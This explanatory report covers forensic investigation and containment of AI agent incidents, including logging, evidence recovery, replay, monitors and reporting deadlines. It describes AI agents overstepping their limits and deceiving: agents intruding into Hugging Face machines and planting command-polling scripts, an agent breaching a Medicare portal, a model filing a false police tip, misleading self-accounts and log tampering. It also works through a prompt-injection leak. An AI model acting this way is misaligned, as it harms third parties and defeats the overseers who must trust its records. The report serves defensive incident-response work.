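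Even a complete list of tool calls may not show how malicious text got into a program. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case involving GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that researches a question and writes a report. A user complained that a report on Nvidia's share price contained false information. The analyst could use the trajectory log to rule out an invention by the model and a manipulated web page, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the program's knowledge base. But the log didn't show which part of the program had loaded the document. The code contained 1,895 calls that could bring in outside text, and the analyst could rule out only 377 of them from the log. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

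Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups such calls by the kind of source they read from. It found the right call in all eight of their test incidents, but it only covers programs whose developers fixed the order of steps in advance, so it wouldn't help with an assistant that chooses its own next step. They also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to log the arguments just before the call that loads the file. With that log, the analyst would have had the name of the poisoned document at once.

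### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The harness, the mail filter and the model provider may each use a different name for the same thing, which makes their logs hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data. Its basic record is the span, which describes one timed operation, such as a model call or tool call. The spans from one task form a trace.

The project also has conventions for generative AI, which specify the names and meanings of fields, but they are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) found that everything in the repository still had the status "Development" in early December, so field names can change. An investigator may have to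 search for the same field under one name in logs from the spring and another in logs from the autumn.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from before the move, covers much of what an investigator needs. It has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, which may differ. Other fields hold the temperature, top-p value, seed and response identifier. The provider's name is less reliable because many services can be reached through OpenAI's interface, and the software may then record OpenAI as the provider of another company's model.

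By default, the software doesn't store the most useful evidence: the standing instructions, the messages, the arguments and results of tool calls, and the retrieved documents. The company would then know that the assistant used its send tool at 10:14, but not what it sent. Even when someone switches on recording of this content, the software doesn't have to store much more than an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If someone edits a document afterwards, the investigator can't tell which text the assistant read.

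Many companies keep only some of their traces to save money. If they keep one in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that they lose the trace of a single leak. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. Software that uploads content this way should do so for every call, including calls whose traces the company won't keep. However, this version of its guidance did not yet define a standard format for the references.

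What a company captures also depends on where it records. Wang points out that a gateway, a server through which a company routes its model traffic, misses any work that an agent does locally. For the email assistant, a gateway would record the model's request to send a file but might miss the harness's decision to block it. The harness has to record that decision itself. Adding such recording to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry is testing whether agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

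Customers of hosted agents depend on what the provider exports. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that lets customers send traces from its platform, including its managed agents, to their own monitoring tools.

### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert tested what an investigator can recover from an agent that nobody had prepared for an investigation. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and gave it various requests, copying the disk after the installation and after each later action. They compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted, and read the program's source code to learn what the files meant.

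Repeating an action did not always leave the same traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled job or add a line to a file of things it checks regularly. Gruber and Hilgert attribute this variation to random sampling, small differences in the context, and replies from outside services, all three of which also affect ordinary reruns.

The configuration files, credential stores, folder layout and pattern of file creation stayed the same across runs, so an investigator can look for the main files in the same places on any similar installation. But the model's reasoning, the sequence of tools it used and the notes it wrote to memory varied. The lack of a scheduled job therefore doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

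The session transcript was the richest source. It contains the messages, the available reasoning and each tool call, with an identifier that links the call to its result. But OpenClaw does not save the full context, so an investigator has to approximate it from memory files, settings backups and log entries that list the available tools. If the user edited a memory file directly, the transcript does not record the edit.

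Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at an action | Reasoning in the session transcript |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent is and what it may do | Settings, instruction files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What the agent has stored while running | Daily notes, user profile, search index |
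| Communication | Who exchanged messages with it, and how | Chat messages, received files |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls with results, history of scheduled jobs |

Gruber and Hilgert checked the categories against published lists of traces from the ChatGPT mobile app and from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and every AI-specific trace fitted. Two categories were empty for AutoGen because the researchers in that study had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions. This was partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging and partly because the researchers had not considered these as types of evidence, which is a good argument for using the categories as a checklist. Gruber and Hilgert themselves examined only one agent, on one operating system, and left out the computer's working memory and network traffic.

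### What each level of access allows

An investigator of OpenClaw can copy the disk, but investigators of other systems may have more or less access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process model with four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) that covers three levels of access, which they call white-box, grey-box and black-box.

| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence within reach | What the investigator can establish |
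|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The model's developer | Weights, training data and all logs | Whether the cause lies in the training data or the model itself |
| Partial | A company that rents the model | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, settings | The path from input to action, and whether the company's own controls worked |
| Outside only | A regulator | Inputs, outputs and timing | That the harmful behaviour occurs, but seldom why |

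An invented case illustrates the levels. A financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its search store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator can show that the assistant's advice is systematically harmful, but can't tell whether the model or its input caused the harm. The provider has already updated the model.

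Investigators should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in nine layers, starting with the memory of the chips that run the model. The assembled context comes second and is usually lost when the request ends, unless someone logged it. Logs, search stores and agent memory rank in the middle. The weights and training data last longest, but the provider normally holds them. This puts the company first affected by an incident at a disadvantage, because the evidence within its reach disappears quickly.

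In their example, Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate confidence as high, medium or low according to access, which is rather coarse. A company with partial access can still be certain that a file left through its own mail server. They acknowledge that methods for tracing behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate, so full access doesn't guarantee certainty. They have not yet tested the process on a collection of real investigations.

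### Reconstructing the forwarded file

Suppose the company with the email assistant kept most of the records in the first table. The investigator starts with logs that the assistant cannot write to. The file server's log shows that the assistant's access token opened the schedule at 10:14:02 and the price file at 10:14:20, and the mail server's log shows that it accepted the message at 10:14:32. The harness's log puts the same events at 10:13:21, 10:13:39 and 10:13:51. All three times are 41 seconds early, so the harness's clock was behind, and the investigator adds 41 seconds to the harness's other times. If only one of the three times had been wrong, a missing or altered entry would be more likely.

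Next, the investigator rebuilds the context of each model call. The run had four:

1. The model read the employee's request and searched the mailbox.
2. It read three emails, one of which contained a hidden line asking for the "current price list", and searched the shared files.
3. It chose two of the files and opened them.
4. It sent them to the supplier.

Identifiers in the harness's records connect each result to the call that produced it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes these recorded links from links that an analyst infers from the order or content of events. The investigator should label the inferred links because the evidence supports them less directly.

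The investigator can then rerun the harness, supplying Monday's recorded replies and results whenever it would call the model or use a tool. With the clock and settings also restored, the harness should assemble the same contexts as it did on Monday. To check this, the investigator compares the hash of each context with the one the harness stored at the time. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which changes if even one character of the text changes.

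This method tests the ordinary software precisely. For example, the rerun would show whether the harness had cut the right schedule out of the search results. But it can't show how likely the model was to choose the price file, because the model never runs. The recorded replies also stop being valid as soon as the investigator changes the context, and the investigator then needs fresh outputs, as in a controlled replay. AGDebugger, a tool that the survey covers, can start such alternative runs from saved checkpoints. The "session replay" in some monitoring products only displays the recorded conversation.

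In the example, the rebuilt contexts of the first two calls match their hashes, but that of the third does not, because the harness had shortened the conversation before that call and had not saved the summary. Token counts help measure how much is missing. If the rebuilt context has 9,400 tokens and the provider charged for 6,200, the harness removed about 3,200. The investigator has to know how the provider counts cached text, though. Holloran notes that OpenAI's input figure includes text cached from earlier requests, while Anthropic reports cached text separately. Someone who took Anthropic's main figure for the total could wrongly conclude that the harness had removed text.

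The investigator should mark the gap and leave it open, especially if a language model helps with the report. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a simulated intrusion in which the attacker wiped the security log between a break-in at a web server and later traffic from a Windows system process. An unconstrained model filled the gap with a direct jump between the two, which is technically impossible. The paper's system, HunterAgent, proposed two steps in between. It found a surviving record that supported one and labelled the other as a lead to investigate.

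The findings about the price file might then look like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The price file left the company at 10:14:32 | Mail server's log and its copy of the message | High |
| The assistant attached it, not the employee | Harness record of the send call, and file server entries for the assistant's token | High |
| The assistant read the hidden line before it chose the files | Stored search result, with a matching hash | High |
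| The line was still in the context when it chose | Summary missing, but the message to the supplier repeats the line's wording | Moderate |
| The line caused the leak | The records fit this, but would also fit a mix-up | Open until a controlled replay |

A single rating for the whole report would understate the first finding or overstate the last. Gruber and Hilgert suggest also classifying each action by its origin: a direct instruction, the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, the agent's own initiative, or indeterminate. The employee directly instructed the agent to send the schedule, but the origin of its sending the price file is indeterminate for now.

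### The agent's own account

After sending both files, the assistant may have told the employee that it had sent the delivery schedule. That message is evidence of what the employee was told, but it doesn't prove what the assistant did. The same model chose the files and wrote the message, so if it confused the two files, its account will probably repeat the mistake. An agent's account can also be deliberately misleading, like the disguised commands in some transcripts from the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

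The written reasoning may also be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider returns, and some leading providers return a summary and an encrypted version rather than the full text.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a system that checks an agent's account of its own work. The agent writes a record of its investigation or task while three separate programs record its tool messages, shell commands and file changes. When the session ends, another program compares the agent's record with the other three and scores how well they agree.

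For the email assistant, the mail server already provides such a check because it keeps a copy of every attachment. But neither method can confirm why the assistant acted. If the assistant wrote that it attached the price file because the supplier needed it, the server's copy can confirm that it attached the file, but no independent log records its reason.

### Checking which model wrote an output

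Logs usually record whatever model name the provider's reply contained. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for stronger evidence through "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. They list this as an unsolved problem. Without such a link, a regulator might test an updated model and wrongly assume it caused the harm.

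A company that runs its own model can solve part of the problem by storing a signed hash of the weights and having the server check the weights file against it on every load. Anyone who later has the weights can confirm that they are the ones the server loaded. If the hashes differ, other methods can help determine whether one model derives from the other.

An investigator can also check the logged text statistically by giving the stated model the recorded context and output and computing the probability it would have assigned to each token. If the log contains a token that the sampling settings should have excluded, the recorded model, settings or context must be wrong. Rounding differences can move a token across the sampling cutoff, so one borderline case proves little. If the run used a fixed seed, the investigator can also repeat the random draws. When the log is accurate, the repeated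 output differs at only a few positions, so many mismatches would suggest a different model or an altered log.

To decide between two versions of a model, A and B, the investigator adds up the differences in log probability over all the tokens:

ln(likelihood ratio) = Σ [ln p_A(token) − ln p_B(token)]

If version A gives each token a log probability that is 0.05 higher on average than version B does, the difference adds up to 10 over a 200-token answer, making the text about 22,000 times as likely under A as under B. Over a ten-token file name, the difference is only 0.5, a ratio of about 1.6. The check can therefore distinguish the versions from a long answer, but it provides only weak evidence about which one produced the short tool call that sent the file.

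Checking whether a recorded text matches a model requires the full context and the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not supply. Even a good match shows only that the text is typical of the model, not that the model wrote it during the incident, since anyone with access to the same model could have produced it later. A provider could address this by signing each output together with its context, model version and time, although customers would still have to trust the provider to sign truthfully.

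### Lost and altered records

OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. Gruber and Hilgert found that the clean-up runs when the logging program starts or its settings change, so restarting the agent two days after an incident would destroy the logs from the day of the incident. Responders should copy those logs before restarting the agent. The transcripts last longer, and when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript file instead of erasing it.

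The EU's AI Act sets a much longer minimum for high-risk systems. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it requires operators to keep logs for at least six months. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, and a recent amendment postponed the requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. If an attacker planted the note about the supplier in January and the assistant acted on it in September, the record of who wrote the note could be gone.

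An agent with access to its own records can change them. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on the machine where it runs, and its tools can edit files there unless the operator restricts them. According to Gruber and Hilgert, a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript is one sign of tampering. The log may last only a day, so investigators may have only that long to compare the two.

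The safer arrangement is to send each record immediately to a server where the agent can add entries but not change them. The server can also link the records with hashes, so that each hash depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is the hash function. If someone edits record 40, its hash changes, and so do all the later ones. An intruder who controls the whole server could recompute them, so the company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else. No chain can reveal an action that the harness never recorded, which is another reason to compare the harness's log with the mail server's.

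Some records stay with the model provider and never reach the company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that no standard procedure exists for getting evidence from a provider, and advise investigators to ask early, before the provider updates the model. A company would do better to agree in its contract which records the provider will keep, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over.

Recording every model call can take much less storage than the raw volume of text, because the harness resends the conversation at every step and most of the text is repeated. A million calls a day with 20,000 tokens each make roughly 80 gigabytes of text a day before compression, at about four bytes a token, or about 15 terabytes in six months. Suppose a run has 50 calls, and its context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 600 with each call. The harness sends 985,000 tokens in total, but only 34,400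 are new. If the company stores each piece of text once and keeps a list of the pieces in each context, the 80 gigabytes a day shrink to about 3.

### How much a company should keep

Keeping all this creates privacy and security risks, even if storage is cheap. Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, an organisation may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The assistant's contexts contain private emails from staff and suppliers, so full logging creates a second copy of much of the mailbox. Holloran warns that the company's monitoring vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. The experts in *Beyond Predictable Paths* add that incident reports can leak data and that attackers may target the reporting system itself.

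Investigators say they can't collect the evidence after the incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models reflects this, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. Partial logging also leaves investigators less certain, because finding no injected text in part of the context does little to rule out an injection.

Software makers have not agreed on whether to record message content by default. Cloudflare's *Tracing* covers two agent frameworks with opposite settings. Think stores messages and tool data only if the developer turns this on, while Flue stores them unless the developer turns it off. A company that moved from Flue to Think without checking the setting could stop recording evidence, and one that moved the other way could start collecting personal data. Wang advises companies to decide, before they start recording content, which systems may record it, what to filter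 out, how long to keep it and who can read it.

OpenTelemetry's option of storing message content separately from traces is the most practical compromise. Staff who manage the assistant's speed and cost can see the traces without the messages, and only investigators with an open case can read the content. The company still holds just as much data.

Filtering reduces the amount of text stored, but it can remove evidence. An injected instruction often contains an address to which the agent should send data, and a filter that deletes email addresses for privacy would delete it. Hashes are safer for documents that the company already keeps under version control. The harness stores the document's identifier and hash, and the investigator later uses them to check that the archived version is the one the assistant read. Hashes don't work for a web page that an attacker can delete, because the text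 can't be recovered from the hash. A sensible rule is to copy text from outside the company, where most injections originate, and hash the rest.

Retention can also depend on what a run did. The company might keep everything for 30 days, then delete the content of most runs, keeping it for a year only if the assistant sent a file outside the company, was blocked from doing something or raised an alert. Everything has to be recorded at first because a rule that started recording only when a file went out would miss the emails the assistant read beforehand. Changes to the assistant's memory need to be kept for the full year in every case, because they take up little space and the run in which an attacker plants a note may look harmless at the time.

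## What should responders do before they know the cause?

Reconstructing the price-file leak and running controlled replays may take days, and the email assistant could send out more files in the meantime. Responders can limit the damage without knowing whether the cause was a mix-up, an attacker or the assistant's own workaround. They need to compare the disruption from restricting the assistant with the harm that would probably result from leaving it unrestricted.

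### Comparing the losses

As with investigating an alert, a containment measure is worth taking when it prevents a larger loss than it costs. Here the loss has to be added up over all the possible causes:

s × Σ pᵢLᵢ > C

Here pᵢ is the probability of cause i, Lᵢ is the expected hourly loss if that cause is real and the assistant keeps running, s is the share of the loss that the measure prevents, and C is the measure's hourly cost. In this invented example, each further leak costs $50,000:

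| Possible cause | Probability | Chance of another leak per hour | Contribution to expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 90% | 0.2% | $90 |
| Prompt injection | 8% | 20% | $800 |
| Uninstructed action | 2% | 5% | $50 |

The expected loss is $940 an hour. Error is by far the most likely cause but accounts for less than a tenth of the loss, so its likelihood is a poor reason to wait.

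Suppose the company can block the assistant from sending files to outsiders, which stops 95% of leaks and costs $150 an hour in lost convenience. It can also pause the assistant, which costs $2,000 an hour.

| Choice | Cost of the measure | Remaining expected loss | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run | $0 | $940 | $940 |
| Block files to outsiders | $150 | $47 | $197 |
| Pause it completely | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

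Over an eight-hour investigation, letting the assistant run would cost about $7,500, and blocking files would cost about $1,600. The team doesn't need precise estimates to see that blocking costs less, because this holds whenever the overall chance of another leak is above about 0.3% an hour.

If an analyst then finds the hidden line and the probability of injection rises to 94%, the expected loss from doing nothing rises to about $9,400 an hour. A complete pause is now better than doing nothing, but the block is still cheapest at about $620 an hour. If the assistant could find other ways to send files and the block stopped only half of the leaks, the block would cost about $4,850 an hour, and the team should pause the assistant instead.

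### When stopping does more harm

Suppose an agent orders medicine for a hospital, and stopping it would cost $50,000 an hour in delayed treatment. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $1 million an hour, the expected loss from leaving the agent on is $10,000 an hour, so the hospital should keep it running and have a pharmacist approve each order. Stopping an agent can also be risky when it is halfway through a task, such as moving a database, because both copies may be unusable until it finishes.

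Teams can work out much of this in advance. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends a decision tree that lists what the team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. The plan must also name someone with authority to act. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which analysts detect a stolen account but don't know who can approve disabling it. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) recommends shutdown controls that management has approved beforehand.

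Partial measures make a false alarm less disruptive. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks argues for reducing an account's privileges or asking for extra authentication while analysts investigate, because disabling accounts is very disruptive when the detection is wrong. Brostron's company sells software that does this, but comparing the harm from each response also supports his argument. Microsoft is testing automatic device isolation that ends after a set time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. The isolated device can still send data to Microsoft's security service, so analysts can keep watching it. A time limit is less suitable for an agent under investigation, because it could restore the agent's access before anyone has found the cause.

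### Measures that suit every cause

Responders should first copy any evidence that their next step might destroy. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* advises them to collect a record of where the agent's outputs went, in addition to the context, tool calls and settings that the harness should already be storing.

If data is still leaving the network, the team should cut the connection first, then immediately copy the evidence. Blocking traffic at the network's edge preserves the agent's memory and files, which a restart may alter or erase.

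| Measure | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Further files sent with the assistant's mail tool | Sharing links and other tools that can carry data |
| Revoke credentials | Use of the assistant's access tokens by anyone | New tokens or accounts that the assistant created |
| Cut outbound traffic | Direct connections to outside addresses | Approved services that pass data on |
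| Pause the agent and its siblings | New decisions by any agent with the same model and a similar task | Scripts and scheduled jobs that run without the model |
| Freeze memory | New planted notes, and use of old ones | The injected email, which is still in the mailbox |

All of these steps work whether the cause is an error, an attack or an uninstructed action, though not equally well. Pausing the siblings, for instance, also protects other employees who received the same malicious email. Freezing memory means making a copy, then preventing the agent from reading or changing the original. Erasing the memory would also stop a planted note from influencing the agent, but it would destroy the evidence of who wrote the note.

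Finding every related version of a model can take longer than expected. OpenAI blocked the hacking test itself on 20 July 2026, but did not report until 23 July that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Six days later, it found and stopped another version that had received little traffic. The search would be easier for a company that keeps a list of its agents and the model each one uses.

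### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

Disconnecting an AI agent from the network is less likely to stop the damage than disconnecting an infected laptop, because the agent acts through accounts on services that run on other machines. If the company disconnects the server that hosts the email assistant, a message that the assistant scheduled with the mail provider will still go out, and a sharing link to the price folder will still work. Anyone who copied the assistant's access token will still be able to use it.

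The July intrusion involved many such footholds. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They put a script there that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results to it. Isolating one machine would have left 40 others compromised, and the scripts would have kept running even if the agents had been stopped. The agents had also obtained access tokens from OpenAI's package server that were valid for a year, and had connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network.

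Responders therefore have to follow the agent's permissions from service to service. TechRadar advises them to stop the process, revoke access grants, and search for what the agent left behind, such as new connected apps, published packages, code changes and notes for other agents. The October practices by NIST, NSA and CISA ask an agent's operator to revoke the credentials that the operator controls. If someone else's agent has broken into an organisation, that organisation must revoke its own credentials.

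### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the intrusion, OpenAI made pausing the default response to serious alerts from the monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions. When these monitors find something concerning, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. If the paged teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

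The new rule changes what responders have to prove. On 27 June, staff traced a network scan to OpenAI's own test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, that explanation would not be enough, because a scan by the company's own agents is still a real scan. The rule might not have applied, though, since it covers alerts from the reasoning monitors and this one came from a network tool. OpenAI is developing separate escalation triggers that include security signals.

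If the rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had paged responders at once, they would have paused the runs about five hours earlier, leaving the agents much less time to read OpenAI's stored secrets.

Teams will pause some harmless runs under this rule. OpenAI has not published how often it pages staff or what a pause costs, so this example assumes that 5 of every 100 pages are real and a pause costs $20,000. If responders clear 80 of the 95 false alarms within 30 minutes and never dismiss a real one, they pause 20 runs at a cost of $400,000. The rule saves money if each real case they stop averts more than $80,000 in losses. If they can clear only 20 false alarms in time, they pause 80 runs, and each real case has to avert more than $320,000. Good records lower this cost by helping responders dismiss more false alarms before the deadline.

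Other drawbacks are harder to measure. A team that wants its experiment to finish may be too quick to dismiss an alert as false, so responders should write down their evidence, and someone outside the team should check a sample of it. An attacker who learned that a company halts its agents when a monitor raises an alert could also plant text to trigger one. Pausing only one run or permission, when that is enough, limits the damage.

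OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a similar approach for its customers' agents, in which a monitor can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem. The company warns that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed and that the monitor may flag legitimate work. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent might send an email before the conversation stops. OpenAI still recommends human approval for consequential actions.

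A monitor outage can also justify a pause. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended actions.

### Building the response into the agent

Even 30 minutes may be too long. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent detect and repair its own incidents while it works.

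AIR follows rules written mostly in plain language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, the condition that counts as an incident, and the repair. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. Its condition is that a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder, and its repair is to delete the copy and check for others. After each tool call, the agent's own model checks the relevant conditions against the current state of the agent's environment. If it finds an incident, it carries out the repair with its normal tools and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

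Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on agents that wrote code, handled objects in a simulated home and used a web browser. They counted only the tasks in which the agent actually caused an incident:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
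| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The column for repairs excludes 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, including posting sensitive files online, because Xiao and colleagues treated the damage as irreversible. AIR checks for an incident after the tool has run, so it would have detected the leaked price file only after the supplier had it, though it could still have blocked the next leak.

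AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, although with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. AIR's checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer. The researchers also wrote the rules from the test's own descriptions of each risk, an advantage a company facing a new kind of incident wouldn't have. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, and some of its repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

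AIR depends on the agent's judgement, which may be what failed. An assistant that confused two files might notice the mistake when it checks the sent message, but one that is following a hidden instruction may conclude that nothing is wrong. AIR also needs the agent to keep its tools during the repair, whereas responders who suspect an attack would want to remove them. AIR seems best suited to quick repairs of familiar mistakes, alongside controls that the agent can't change.

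### How long it took to tell the victims

People outside the company may also need to contain the damage. Suppliers whose prices have leaked can change their bids, and an organisation with a security flaw can fix it, but only if someone tells them. Two cases from 2026 show where delays occur.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to date the events. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was performing example tasks on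 randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company discovers it | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company tells the victim | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |

The usual figure for the Medicare case is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The 84 days run from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in.

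In both cases, most of the delay came before the company noticed anything, so faster notification could not have removed it. Anthropic stopped the testing process when it discovered the tip, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, but police still called the overall delay unacceptable. The tip did little harm because the police website had flagged it as spam.

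OpenAI's 29-day delay is harder to defend, because by then it knew its own agent had entered the portal. It did not need to know why the agent did so before warning the owner. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so anyone else could apparently have exploited it for nearly three months.

The agency lost time as well. OpenAI emailed a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, and they found the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A sender should therefore also phone, or contact the national cyber agency, and ask for confirmation. Organisations can help by publishing a security contact that someone monitors around the clock.

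A victim that is notified late can also lose evidence. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. After an 84-day delay, a victim with that policy would have less than a week to save the logs from the day of the intrusion.

### When the legal deadlines start

Four recent sets of rules impose deadlines for reporting AI incidents to authorities. They differ in when the reporting period starts and in how much a developer must know about the cause.

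| Rules | Deadline | The clock starts when | Whether the cause matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident | A reasonable likelihood that the system led to the harm is enough |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer learns that its model was involved | A reasonable suspicion of a link is enough |
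| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Partly, because the law lists specific kinds of event |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Partly, as in California |

Under the EU rules, a developer has to connect its system to the harm but doesn't have to decide whether an error or an attack caused it. Under SB 53, the developer has to classify the incident further. The law covers four kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Neither the Medicare breach nor the Philadelphia tip injured anyone, so SB 53 probably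 didn't require a report on either.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The AI Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. None of the four would normally cover the leaked price file. But if the file contained personal data, European data protection law could require a report within 72 hours after the company learns of the leak, whatever the cause.

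Reporting deadlines that start when a developer becomes aware of an incident give it no legal reason to look harder for incidents, and they would not have shortened the 72 days in the Philadelphia case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis in its slides for NIST's workshop, published as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That is a good argument against requiring a full explanation within days, but a weaker one against requiring an early notice. The AI Act allows an incomplete first report, and the code of practice asks for updates while an incident is unresolved.

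The AI Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in ways that could affect a later analysis of the cause. A team that copies the system first can contain it and still keep the evidence for that analysis.

### What a first notice can say

The agencies' October practices recommend notifying every party whose systems an agent exploited, even if that party was not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with its responders, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The first message can be much shorter. The company with the email assistant might write this to a supplier whose prices leaked:

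| | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Known | At 10:14 on Monday, our AI email assistant sent a file containing your current prices to another supplier. We have blocked it from sending files outside the company. |
| Suspected | A hidden instruction in an email may have caused this. The other supplier has probably opened the file. |
| Unknown | We don't know whether the assistant sent your prices to anyone else. So far we have checked only Monday's mail log. |
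| Next | We have asked the other supplier to delete the file. We will write again by noon on Wednesday, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The notice states which log the company has checked, because "we found no evidence of further leaks" could otherwise mean that nobody had looked. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was fairly specific. It said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. But Information Age describes it as an email about a "security vulnerability", which a busy reader could mistake for an ordinary tip about a flaw. The subject line should make clear that someone or something has already gained access.

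Responders should list the cause as "suspected" until replays or other evidence support it. Anthropic, for example, ran more tests and then withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins. If a company tells suppliers that a hacker was responsible and later finds that its AI assistant confused two file names, it will have to send them all a correction.

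## How can one tell that a failure rate has changed or that a repair has worked?

To tell whether a failure rate has changed or a repair has worked, the company has to compare failure rates over many outputs. Suppose the email assistant normally attaches the wrong file to 5 in every 1,000 messages. At that rate, two wrong files in one morning could occur by chance, and so could one correct file after a repair, so neither is enough to show that the rate has changed.

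### Signs of a change

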